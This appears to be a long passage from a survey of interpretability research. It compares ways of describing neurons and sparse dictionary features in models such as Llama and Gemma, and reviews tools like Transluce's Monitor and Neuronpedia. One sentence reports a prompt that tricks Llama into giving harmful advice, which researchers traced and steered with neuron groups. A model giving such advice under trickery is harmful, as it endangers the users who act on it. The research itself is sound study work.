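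ROTATE looks for directions close to a weight vector w whose projections single out a few tokens. It measures this by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores minus 3. A direction that raised one token in a thousand by a fixed amount and left the others alone would have a kurtosis of about 995. If it raised half of them, the kurtosis would be −2. The search adjusts a direction v to minimise

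−λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets how much concentration on a few tokens counts against staying close to w. After finding one direction, ROTATE masks its most extreme tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

For a sample of Gemma neurons, the researchers checked where each channel's top tokens ranked in the neuron's own projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what random tokens would have. ROTATE could be recovering meanings that ordinary projection hides, or creating them. Ablation supports the first explanation. Removing a channel from a neuron's gate vector reduced the activation to nearly zero on the texts that best matched that channel, while removing a different channel hardly changed it.

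Channels can describe both the inputs that trigger each polarity of a neuron and the tokens that polarity promotes, as with one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Its activation is positive on code with comparisons and minus signs, where it promotes "negative", "positive" and dashes. Its activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "until", "wasn't" and "waiting".

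### ROTATE against Transluce's descriptions

Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's descriptions with Transluce's for 150 random neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each polarity, a language model merged the descriptions of channels from the neuron's two input vectors into one description. Gemini 3 Flash then judged which method's description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the descriptions, and counted it as a tie if the two judgments differed.

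The texts came from three sources: a neuron's 100 strongest activations in the Pile, a large text collection; its activations ranked 100 to 500 there; and its 100 strongest in Transluce's held-out web pages. ROTATE won in nearly all settings. Its lead over Transluce was largest for ranks 100 to 500, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the layer. Avrahamy and colleagues attribute this to Transluce relying on the most extreme activations, while the weights determine the neuron's response at every activation level.

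This is good evidence that Transluce's descriptions leave out part of what activates these neurons. It is weaker evidence that ROTATE's descriptions are more accurate overall, because every text in the test activated the neuron. A description that covers many topics is more likely to fit such a text, and it isn't penalized for including topics that don't activate the neuron. ROTATE's descriptions have this advantage because they combine up to 25 channels from each input vector.

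Although ROTATE finds its channels without any data, the explainer that named them also received activating texts from the Pile, so the comparison is not purely between weights and texts. A simpler baseline gave an explainer 20 top texts from the Pile and the top tokens from ordinary vocabulary projection. This baseline nearly tied with ROTATE on the strongest Pile activations but did worse on the other two sets.

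### Effects that pass through later layers

Vocabulary projection treats a neuron's output vector as if it went straight to the final scores. This is a fair approximation near the end of a model, but a neuron in layer 3 of Llama has about 28 layers after it. Its main effect may be to activate other neurons, or to store information that attention moves to another position. The tokens nearest to its output vector may then have little to do with its role.

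*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how closely output vectors in MLP blocks align with any single token in the vocabulary. In its baseline model, a random direction had a cosine similarity of 0.143 with its closest token. The median output vector scored slightly below this in the first two thirds of the layers and only 0.006 above it in the last third. This suggests that a single top token is weak evidence of a neuron's effect on the output, especially in early layers. Some projections may still be meaningful, because a neuron could promote a group of related tokens without aligning closely with any one of them.

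Results from the other methods are consistent with this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones. ROTATE also depends on the vocabulary, and in Llama, 71% of its channel descriptions in layer 18 passed a test of whether they identified texts that activate the neuron, compared with about 50% in layers 4 and 8. Choosing at random gave 20% to 25%.

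In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues measured how often a neuron affects the output at a later position in the text. For each token that Llama had to predict, they found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the token's score. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons were active at a position before the one where Llama made the prediction. Projection at the position where the neuron is active would not reveal such an effect.

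The same problem affects exemplars, which show where a neuron is active but not which words caused the activation. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was increasingly likely to be further back in the text.

ADAG uses attribution as evidence for both what excites a neuron and what the neuron does to the output. To estimate a neuron's contribution to a token's score, it multiplies the neuron's activation by the estimated change in the score per unit of activation. If the activation is 3 and each unit raises the score of "Austin" by 0.2, the neuron contributes 0.6 to that score. The estimate covers paths through later layers but simplifies some of their nonlinear steps.

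ADAG applies this to groups of neurons in a circuit and writes separate descriptions of what excites each group and what the group does to the output. For the output description, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the prompts and each group's contributions to the most likely next tokens. The same model then predicts those contributions from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and estimated contributions.

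On the state-capitals task, ADAG's descriptions of what neurons do to the output scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.65 for human descriptions. Their average scores for describing inputs were almost equal. For the group of neurons related to states, the human description scored 0.93 on inputs but only 0.48 on outputs. These averages cover just eight groups in one task, and ADAG kept the best-scoring of several candidates for each description. The descriptions also apply only to the prompts they were based on, so "promotes Austin" may not be true of the same neurons in a recipe or a piece of code.

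### Choosing a description for a purpose

Input-side descriptions are the right kind for finding which neurons respond to a topic, and Transluce's descriptions passed the input test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues more often than any alternative. A search for "medication" in Transluce's database should return neurons that are active on medical text, but the results should not be used as a list of neurons that would make Llama recommend medication.

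Output-side evidence predicts the effect of an intervention better than input-side evidence does, but it is still unreliable for single neurons, since at best 46% of the descriptions passed the output test. It makes more sense to use these descriptions to choose candidates, then change each neuron's activation on prompts like the ones of interest and measure the result. The polarity should match the intended intervention, since making a neuron's activation negative promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, which is another reason not to choose candidates by the scores of their input-side descriptions.

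Vocabulary projection is a low-compute first step for neurons in the last layers. For earlier neurons, amplification or attribution is safer because both take later layers into account. Some neurons in any layer are hard to describe by their output tokens because they don't promote particular words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of units that track position in a text, and Avrahamy and colleagues add mechanisms that regulate how confident the model's predictions are. A neuron that made every prediction slightly less certain would have a measurable effect on the output, but its list of top tokens would not help identify it.

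## Neurons or sparse dictionary features as the unit to describe

Since 2023, many researchers have described dictionary features instead of neurons. Their argument has four premises: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, a neuron that mixes concepts can't be described both briefly and accurately, dictionary features are closer to single concepts than neurons are, and a dictionary leaves out little of what the model computes.

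Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, built dictionaries for a very small model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Their sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector x of all 512 activations at a token as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the activation of one dictionary feature, which is zero or positive. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors to minimise

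squared reconstruction error + α × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active at any token, and α sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 features, or eight per neuron.

### More concepts than neurons

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so its size is not evidence of how many concepts a model holds. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. Better evidence would be concepts that have their own features but not their own neurons.

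Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases on neurons and on features from transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP block's output from its input. For each phrase, they checked the text that most activated the selected feature or neuron. Features were active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and neurons in almost none. Neurons could still separate texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, so they carried the information, but other things activated them more strongly.

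The main objection to dictionary features is that they depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder directions and between the decoder directions. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Across nine smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Some of these had accurate descriptions, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses features people would find meaningful.

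*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if two runs find different features, they cannot both have recovered the one true set. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features it uses. An older SAE design with the penalty shown above was more stable across runs than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

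*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. It found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually, but groups of them cover the same small subspaces in every run. This suggests that each run finds the same real structure but divides it into different features. The finding is of little help in writing descriptions, because each description covers an individual feature.

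### Whether features are easier to describe

One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short phrase describes all four, though one could still describe the neuron's strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a language model could tell apart the texts that activate different units. The model did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when they were sampled from the whole range.

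Earlier comparisons favoured features more clearly, but some did not test them against neurons in the middle of an MLP block. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's simulation method to score 150 features in each layer's residual stream. The features scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. But the residual stream has no favoured axes, so scoring higher than its coordinates is weak evidence that features are better than MLP neurons.

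In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), paid raters judged random units and rated features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. Here too, "neuron" meant any coordinate of a layer's vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function came before it.

Some features also have narrower meanings than their descriptions suggest. Cunningham and colleagues found one that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because other features covered those in words such as "we'll" and "don't". Removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. In a larger dictionary, one feature often becomes several, which researchers call feature splitting.

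A less obvious problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should cover. If a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", the general feature may stay inactive on "lion". The description "words starting with L" then looks right on almost every exemplar but fails on "lion", and no one could guess that exception from the description. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in first-letter features, using SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found more of it in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features.

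### What a dictionary leaves out

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and a dictionary has one feature for each. With α = 2, using both features gives no reconstruction error and a penalty of 2 × 4, for a total of 8. Using only the first feature gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 2 × 3, for a total of 7. Dropping the weaker activation therefore gives a lower training loss. This removes only a tenth of the vector's squared length, but if the model's answer depends on the second neuron, it removes all the information relevant to that answer.

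Marks and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by keeping them as separate units in their circuits and then removing them. Removing the errors of dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. So describing every feature can still leave out information that the model needs.

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of how much the omission matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in MLP blocks of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the blocks' output. The corrected neurons reconstructed the output less accurately than transcoders but changed the model's predictions less. Without the trained correction, the neurons did badly on both measures.

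Training dictionaries also takes a lot of computation. Paulo and Belrose trained each of their SAEs for Pythia-160M on 8 billion tokens, and each SAE covers one MLP block of a model with about a fiftieth of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters. Covering a whole model takes a dictionary for each layer, and researchers who want to follow a model through its training have to train or adapt dictionaries for different checkpoints.

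### Neurons inside the dictionaries

Neurons avoid these drawbacks because they are already part of the model. Everyone who studies a given model works with the same neurons, and together their activations determine the MLP block's output exactly.

Many dictionary features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of each feature in 13 public transcoders with those of every neuron, treating a neuron's two polarities as separate units. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron were a minority of the dictionary but usually accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. Matches were much rarer in early layers.

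These features were also the most likely to reappear in another training run. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 features from a dictionary of 32,000 recurred, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 recurred, roughly the same as the layer's 20,480 neuron polarities. However, only 10,500 of the 22,000 matched neurons, so the dictionary may contain some stable features that neurons do not provide.

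A test of addition in Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching transcoder features, and removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing other features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

A description of such a feature covers only part of the matching neuron's activity. In the layer examined, these features were active about a third as often as the matching neurons. A feature's description may therefore look cleaner partly because the transcoder has removed the neuron's weaker activations.

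### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues had also found that features give much smaller circuits than neurons do. They studied subject–verb agreement, in which a model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". About 100 features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half the performance took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each error term counted as one unit even though it is a whole vector.

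Arora and colleagues challenged this result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used the same task and nearly the same two measures. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For a circuit C in a model M,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

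To compute m(C), they fix every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. For m(M∖C), they fix the circuit's units instead, and for m(∅) they fix all units. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything fixed, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the rest working, then faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.4 / 4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without it.

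Arora and colleagues built circuits from neuron activations, measured before the MLP block projects them back to the residual stream, instead of from the block's outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, those outputs have 4,096 coordinates that mix the contributions of all 14,336 neurons. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller until Arora and colleagues also changed how they selected the units.

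### How RelP estimates a neuron's contribution

Activation patching measures a neuron's contribution directly. A researcher runs the model on one sentence, replaces the neuron's activation with its value from another sentence, and measures the change in m. Doing this for every neuron in Llama would take 458,752 runs per token position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by the gradient, which is how fast m changes as the activation changes. But gradients in deep networks are noisy, and they describe only the effects of very small changes.

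*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multiplication but replaces the gradient with one from a simplified model. That model fixes three things at their values for the current text: the normalisation scale, the attention weights, and the part of SiLU that determines how far the gate is open. Most of the remaining calculation is linear, so contributions add up.

The gated MLP needs one more rule because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. For example, the toy neuron with w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1) has dot products of 4 and 2 on the input z = (3, 1), so its activation is 0.982 × 4 × 2 = 7.86. With 0.982 held constant, the gradient is 0.982 × (2w₁ + 4w₂) = (5.89, −1.96). Multiplying this by the input gives contributions of 17.68 and −1.96, which add up to 15.71, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves them to 8.84 and −0.98, which add up to 7.86.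 Without this half rule, the estimate would double each time a path passed through an MLP block.

On a task where GPT-2 Large must identify who received an object, RelP's estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching results, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The test covered the outputs of whole MLP blocks, so it does not show how accurate RelP is for individual neurons.

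Arora and colleagues independently developed the same method and applied it to neurons. It needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients, which they had used before, averages gradients over ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, as small as the circuits of SAE features, came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. They measured both on the original Llama, not the simplified one, so errors in RelP could make a circuit larger than necessary but could not make a bad circuit look faithful.

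Neuron activations also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama, the method still worked when the researchers selected neurons without using pairs of singular and plural sentences, which matters because most real prompts don't come in such pairs.

### What a small circuit proves

The result undermines the claim that researchers need dictionaries to find small circuits, but it does not show that the neurons in those circuits are easy to understand. Faithfulness and completeness depend only on which neurons are in the circuit, so meaningless neuron descriptions would not change either measure.

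Some published descriptions miss the neuron's role. Arora and colleagues read the exemplars of L17/N4140+, an important neuron for subject–verb agreement, and concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages, but Transluce's description is about words for qualities or categories. For addition, Arora and colleagues found that L21/N10677- contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1, but its description is about the word "and" before lists.

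Another neuron, L28/N10436-, contributed when the sum ended in 7. Its description is about years, with "2017" and "1797" as examples. In both, brackets enclose the first three digits, so the neuron was active just before the 7. It probably makes 7 more likely as the next token, which would explain its activity in both years and sums. A description based on the neuron's effect on the output might have captured this.

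Subject–verb agreement is also a narrow test. It has four sentence patterns and a choice between two verb forms, and linguists know in advance what information the model needs. A task such as deciding whether to refuse a request may involve many more neurons. Even for agreement, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that thorough circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they respond with ADAG's automatic grouping.

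The state-capitals task is better evidence that neurons can be readable. The six groups of neurons match the steps that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model with a type of transcoder. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and already knew the earlier categories. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every task. The steering results do not have this weakness, because choosing neurons by their descriptions does not guarantee that steering them will change the answer as expected. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama still answered with a state capital, but for another state.

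Dictionaries still have an advantage for some concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons in layer 22 that all have other meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. They regard this as preliminary evidence that dictionaries can separate some real mixtures, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

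### Training models to have readable neurons

Training models whose neurons each have a single meaning would remove the need to choose between neurons and dictionary features, but Bricken and colleagues tried limiting how many neurons are active at once and concluded that this would not fully work. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can predict that word with certainty, but the other three words remain equally likely when the neuron is off, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, two equally likely words remain whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favours the second neuron because its loss is lower.

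Limiting neuron activity during training can still make neurons much easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that descriptions of 100 neurons in a model trained this way scored 0.866 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. That is 43% higher than the score for an ordinary model with the same prediction error, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 0.61. One neuron responded to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", and another to loud noises.

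At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

For each of 20 simple tasks, they then found the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention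 head copies this information to the end of the string.

This is much closer to a full explanation than a list of 200 neurons, but the sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the capabilities of leading models. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two, but describe the results as preliminary.

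A replication in February 2026, with models trained on simple stories, also found smaller circuits in most comparisons but raised doubts about whether they were faithful. One test counted "is" as the correct answer after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 units, compared with about 10 in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she". If a search can find a circuit for a skill the model doesn't have, a circuit's good performance is weak evidence that the model uses it.

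The same replication found units whose meaning changed once the rest of the model was switched off. It also searched for a circuit for choosing "him" or "her" using only sentences with one man and one woman. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people were the same gender, although the full model was right about 81% of the time. The replication set unused units to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

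These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. For one circuit, Gao and colleagues have evidence that does not depend on the search. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text, so the researchers predicted that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model did make these mistakes.

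The criticism applies less directly to Arora and colleagues' circuits, because RelP ranks neurons by their estimated contribution, whereas Gao and colleagues' method searches for whatever set of units performs well. But fixing thousands of neurons at their averages can still remove influences that normally cancel each other out. Testing the circuits while switching off different random subsets of the other neurons would be a stricter check.

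### What an exhaustive description would cover

Transluce's database has entries for both polarities of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. This finite set of neurons produces all of the MLP blocks' output. But the database does not cover attention, and an entry may not describe everything its neuron responds to.

Researchers can describe every feature in a sparse dictionary, but a larger dictionary, or a second one of the same size, would contain other features. Dictionaries with 131,000 features for each of Llama's 32 MLP blocks would need about 4.2 million descriptions. At Transluce's price of about 2.3 cents each, these would cost nearly $100,000, and they would not cover whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct.

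A search for a concept may find nothing for different reasons in a dictionary and in a list of neurons. A dictionary may lack the feature because of its size or the training run. In a list of neurons, the concept may be spread over several neurons, all listed under other names, as "red" is in Gemma.

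## Interfaces for reading and steering a model's internals

A database of descriptions is more useful when people can connect it to what the model is doing in a particular conversation. Interfaces built for this let users do some or all of the following: look up a unit and its description, see which units are active, trace part of an answer to the units that contributed to it, and change those units to see how the answer changes. Transluce's Monitor offers all four functions for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

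Software companies also sell "LLM observability" tools, but these mostly log prompts, answers, costs, delays and errors. They work even with models that a customer can reach only over the internet, whereas Monitor needs access to the model's activations. Transluce also makes Docent, which summarises and searches the transcripts of AI agents and does not look inside the model. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) argues that observing a model's internals while it serves users requires a purpose-built system.

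### Finding the active neurons

Neurons differ in how large their activations usually are, so a list sorted by raw activation would favour the same few neurons every time. In activation mode, Monitor instead sorts neurons by

score = activation / extreme quantile.

For positive activations, the quantile is the value that the neuron exceeds on only one token in 100,000. For negative activations, it is the value that the neuron falls below equally rarely. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a quantile of 1.6 scores 1.25, and one with an activation of 5 and a quantile of 10 scores 0.5. The first neuron ranks higher because its activation is more unusual for that neuron, although the second may have a larger effect on the residual stream.

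Dasdan and colleagues worked out from the published code what Monitor displays when the user has not selected any tokens. Monitor covers every token of the conversation, including the chat template and Llama's answer. For each neuron, it keeps only activations in the most extreme 0.001% at either end and drops those whose descriptions Transluce's software has not flagged as interesting. It then shows the neuron's highest remaining score.

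This filter should produce a fairly short list. If the conversation resembled the texts used to compute the quantiles, each token would have about nine neurons in the extreme ranges (458,752 × 0.00002), so 1,000 tokens would give at most about 9,200 entries. The lists that Dasdan and colleagues downloaded had between 35,416 and 80,809 entries, or 8% to 18% of Llama's neurons. In addition, 38.3% of the scores were negative, meaning that the activation and its quantile had opposite signs. This would almost never happen if the activation were beyond its quantile. The public site may therefore have used a looser filter than the code suggests.

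### Tracing a token to neurons

An unusually active neuron may have had no influence on the answer. In attribution mode, the user selects a token that Llama wrote, and Monitor estimates each neuron's contribution to it as

attribution = activation × gradient of log p(token),

where the gradient is how fast the token's log-probability rises as the neuron's activation rises.

In the earlier toy model with three tokens, each unit of the neuron's activation raises the score of "year" by 3, leaves "campaign" unchanged and lowers "soup" by 1. At an activation of 1, their probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, respectively. The gradient for a token is the change in its own score minus the probability-weighted average change across the three tokens. That average is 0.879 × 3 − 0.002 × 1, or 2.63, so the gradient for "year" is 3 − 2.63 = 0.37. Multiplying this by the activation of 1 gives 0.37.

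| Token | Monitor's attribution | Actual change in log-probability due to the neuron | Attribution by Goodfire's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| year | 0.37 | 1.22 | 2.33 |
| campaign | −2.63 | −1.78 | −0.67 |
| soup | −3.63 | −2.78 | −1.67 |

The actual change is the difference between setting the neuron to 1 and setting it to 0. For "year", Monitor's estimate is less than a third of the actual change. The model already gives "year" a high probability because of this neuron, so a little more activation would hardly raise that probability. A neuron can therefore rank low in attribution mode because its effect is already so large.

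The last column uses a formula from Goodfire, which released a similar interface a month before Monitor. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes taking the gradient of the token's score minus the average score of all tokens. Goodfire found the gradient of the log-probability confusing because it mixes units that promote the chosen token with units that suppress its rivals. Subtracting the average excludes units that raise every token's score equally. In the toy model, this formula gives the same result however confident the model's prediction is. In a real model, both gradients only approximate the effects of units that act through later layers.

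### Grouping neurons by their descriptions

Users can't realistically read tens of thousands of entries, so Monitor groups neurons with what Transluce calls an AI linter, named after the programs that scan source code for likely mistakes. It is meant to draw attention to concepts that seem out of place, such as the Bible in a question about decimal numbers.

According to Dasdan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini first shortens each description, and an OpenAI embedding model converts the short version into a vector. A clustering program then merges groups of similar descriptions until the average cosine distance between any two groups exceeds 0.6. GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group and rates how similar its members are. Monitor displays only groups of at least three neurons.

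Small differences in wording can decide whether a group appears. Suppose three active neurons have the descriptions "Indian rupee amounts", "currency symbols" and "Indian cities". The distance between the first two is 0.35, and their distances from "Indian cities" are 0.50 and 0.75. The program merges the first two, but their average distance from the third is 0.625, so it stops there, and a pair is too small to display. If the explainer had worded the first description differently, and its distance from "Indian cities" were 0.40, the average would be 0.575 and the user would see a group of three.

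OpenAI had used much the same procedure in 2023. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, its researchers describe embedding the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, clustering them and having GPT-4 label the clusters. Monitor applies the idea only to the neurons that stand out in one conversation.

Even the grouped view is long: Dasdan and colleagues got between 286 and 755 clusters per prompt, with an average of 575. The clusters' stated sizes added up to between 2,189 and 7,130 neurons, while the lists of neurons with non-negative scores typically had 21,000 to 50,000 entries, so most listed neurons belonged to no displayed cluster.

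The downloaded cluster list was sorted by size and did not include activations. A cluster ranks high when many active neurons have similar descriptions, even if those neurons are not especially active or important. Some prominent cluster titles also repeated the setting of the prompt, as expected when descriptions are based on the text that activates a neuron. Clusters that the prompt does not explain are more likely to be informative, and a user may have to scroll to find them.

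Transluce's later system ADAG groups neurons by their estimated role in a task instead of by the wording of their descriptions. A mistaken description therefore would not put a neuron in the wrong group, although it could still mislead readers of the results. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to find groups responsible for the effect of a prompt that tricks Llama into giving harmful advice, and could steer the model with them.

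### Steering by search

Monitor's search also uses embeddings. The user types a phrase such as "Indian currency", and the software ranks neurons by how close their descriptions are to it. The user can then suppress or strengthen the best matches and have Llama answer again.

By default, suppressing a concept sets 500 neurons to zero, while strengthening a concept fixes 50 neurons at half their extreme quantile. Suppression can use more neurons because most of them will be almost inactive in any given conversation, and setting those to zero changes little. The 50 strengthened neurons all add their output vectors to the residual stream, even when the text is unrelated to the concept.

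Strengthening sets a neuron's activation to a fixed value instead of multiplying it, so it can make an active neuron less active. If a neuron's quantile is 6, strengthening sets its activation to 3, which is a large increase from near zero but a decrease from 5. Both polarities of a neuron share one activation, so suppressing the neuron because of its description for one polarity also removes whatever it contributes in the other, unless the software checks the sign first.

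Transluce's input-side descriptions, which cover the text that activates a neuron, are more useful for choosing neurons to suppress than neurons to strengthen. If mentions of rupees seem to be interfering with Llama's answer, a neuron that is active on rupee amounts is a reasonable candidate to suppress. The result of strengthening that neuron depends on its effect on the output, which these descriptions predict little better than guessing.

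### One question through the whole system

A commenter on Transluce's launch letter on the forum LessWrong used Monitor to correct a letter-counting mistake by Llama. When asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama answered that there were none. The commenter found clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, took them to be about "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then answered that "berry" has two Rs.

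An error in a description could have affected nearly every step of this process. The software that flags interesting descriptions could have hidden a neuron that matters for counting letters if its description was dull. The linter could have put a neuron for "Rs" in a different group, or in none, if its description was about newspaper prices. Either error would have left the commenter with fewer clues.

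An overly narrow description could have been more misleading. Suppose some of these neurons respond to the letters "rs" in any context, but their exemplars happened to be Indian news articles. The explainer would have described them as being about rupees, the linter would have put them in the same clusters, and suppressing them would have had the same effect on the answer, but the explanation that Llama confused letters with money would have been wrong.

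If the user selects neurons by searching their descriptions, the same descriptions are used both to suggest the explanation and to choose the neurons for testing it. The measured change in Llama's answer is evidence about the neurons that Monitor altered, not about whether their descriptions are accurate. The commenter could have checked the explanation by reading the neurons' exemplars and by asking about a letter unrelated to currency, such as the Ls in "jelly". Suppressing an equal number of other active neurons would have shown whether the choice of neurons mattered.

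### Three other interfaces

OpenAI's neuron viewer, built mostly by Nick Cammarata and William Saunders according to OpenAI's credits, lets visitors look up a neuron in GPT-2 XL and read its description, score and exemplars. It shows stored results and has no controls for steering the model. This makes it cheap to host and well suited to checking a description, but someone puzzled by an answer from GPT-2 XL would not know which of the 307,200 neurons to look up.

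Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players described what neurons in GPT-2 respond to. In 2024, he and Joseph Bloom turned it into a platform for dictionary features. The announcement called the site's automatic descriptions "not currently amazing" and warned that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, so the site let users test whether a feature was active on their own text. In one demonstration, a feature that seemed to be about Star Wars was active on the names Obi-Wan and Palpatine.

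By late 2026, Neuronpedia covered about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than 50 million searchable units. Users can search for units by description or run a text through a model to find the units the text activates most. They can also steer many of the models with features or directions they supply themselves. The site hosts a tool, released by Anthropic in 2025, that traces an output by graphing the units behind it and the connections between them. Monitor's attribution mode, by contrast, gives each neuron a single number, so it does not show whether one neuron acted through another. Neuronpedia also hosts newer methods that don't use units, such as the one in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which translates whole activation vectors into text.

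Most of Neuronpedia's units are dictionary features, but some are neurons. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a page design for neurons in OpenAI's sparse model of Python code. It shows positive and negative activations side by side, with a separate description for each. One neuron is most negative on the function name "sorted" and most positive on the keyword "for". General-purpose explainers had produced unhelpful descriptions such as "snippets of code", so Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote an explainer specifically for Python. They caution that this release has not been fully validated.

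Neuronpedia also shows where a description comes from. On its page for one feature of Llama-3.1-8B, the description is "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". The page lists the method (OpenAI's), the explainer model (GPT-4o-mini) and the text collection, and shows that the description has no score. Because the site has descriptions from many sources, these details help readers tell an untested description from one that has passed a test. Visitors can also have a different model write another description on the spot.

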